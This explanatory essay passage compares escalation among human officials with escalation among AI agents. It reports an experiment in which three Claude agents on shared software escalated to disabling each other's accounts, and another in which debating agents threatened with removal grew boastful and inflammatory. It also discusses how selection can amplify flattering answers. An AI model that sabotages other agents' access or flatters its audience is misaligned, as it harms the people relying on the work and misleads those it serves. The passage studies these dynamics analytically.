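Conflict can escalate when agents have incompatible instructions. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) in which three Claude agents worked on the same software without knowing about each other. Each assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and the conflict escalated until they were disabling each other's accounts. Their actions seem to have been strategic complements, but the agents were not competing for a superior's approval.

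### Costs, careers and replacement

Most AI agents don't have careers or face prison, and it is unclear whether they have private opinions in the human sense. So models of officials who repress people to prove their loyalty, or who hide their views from neighbours, don't apply directly to them.

Instructions can imitate some of these pressures. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), debating agents were told that the loser would be removed from the platform. They boasted more and used more inflammatory language than agents in an ordinary debate, though adding a fair judge reduced both. This shows that a threat can change how agents argue, but not that they fear removal.

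AI models also lack a limit that applies to workers in a tournament, who stop increasing their effort when the gain is no longer worth the burden. A more flattering answer is no harder for a model to write. The closest equivalent to this limit is the training penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Selection can also cause escalation without ambition, because developers keep some answers and models and discard others. Suppose a model's messages vary in boldness with a standard deviation of 1, and an audience always prefers the bolder of two. If each round of training makes the model reproduce the winning messages exactly, then after ten rounds its average message is as bold as the boldest of 1,024 original messages would be on average, about 3.2 units above the original average. If each round also restores the original variety around the new average, the model gains 5.6 units in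 ten rounds and continues at the same pace. The ruler's purges escalated in the same way once newcomers modelled themselves on the survivors.

Real developers don't always select for more of the same trait, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. But selection could still strengthen a trait that developers aren't measuring.
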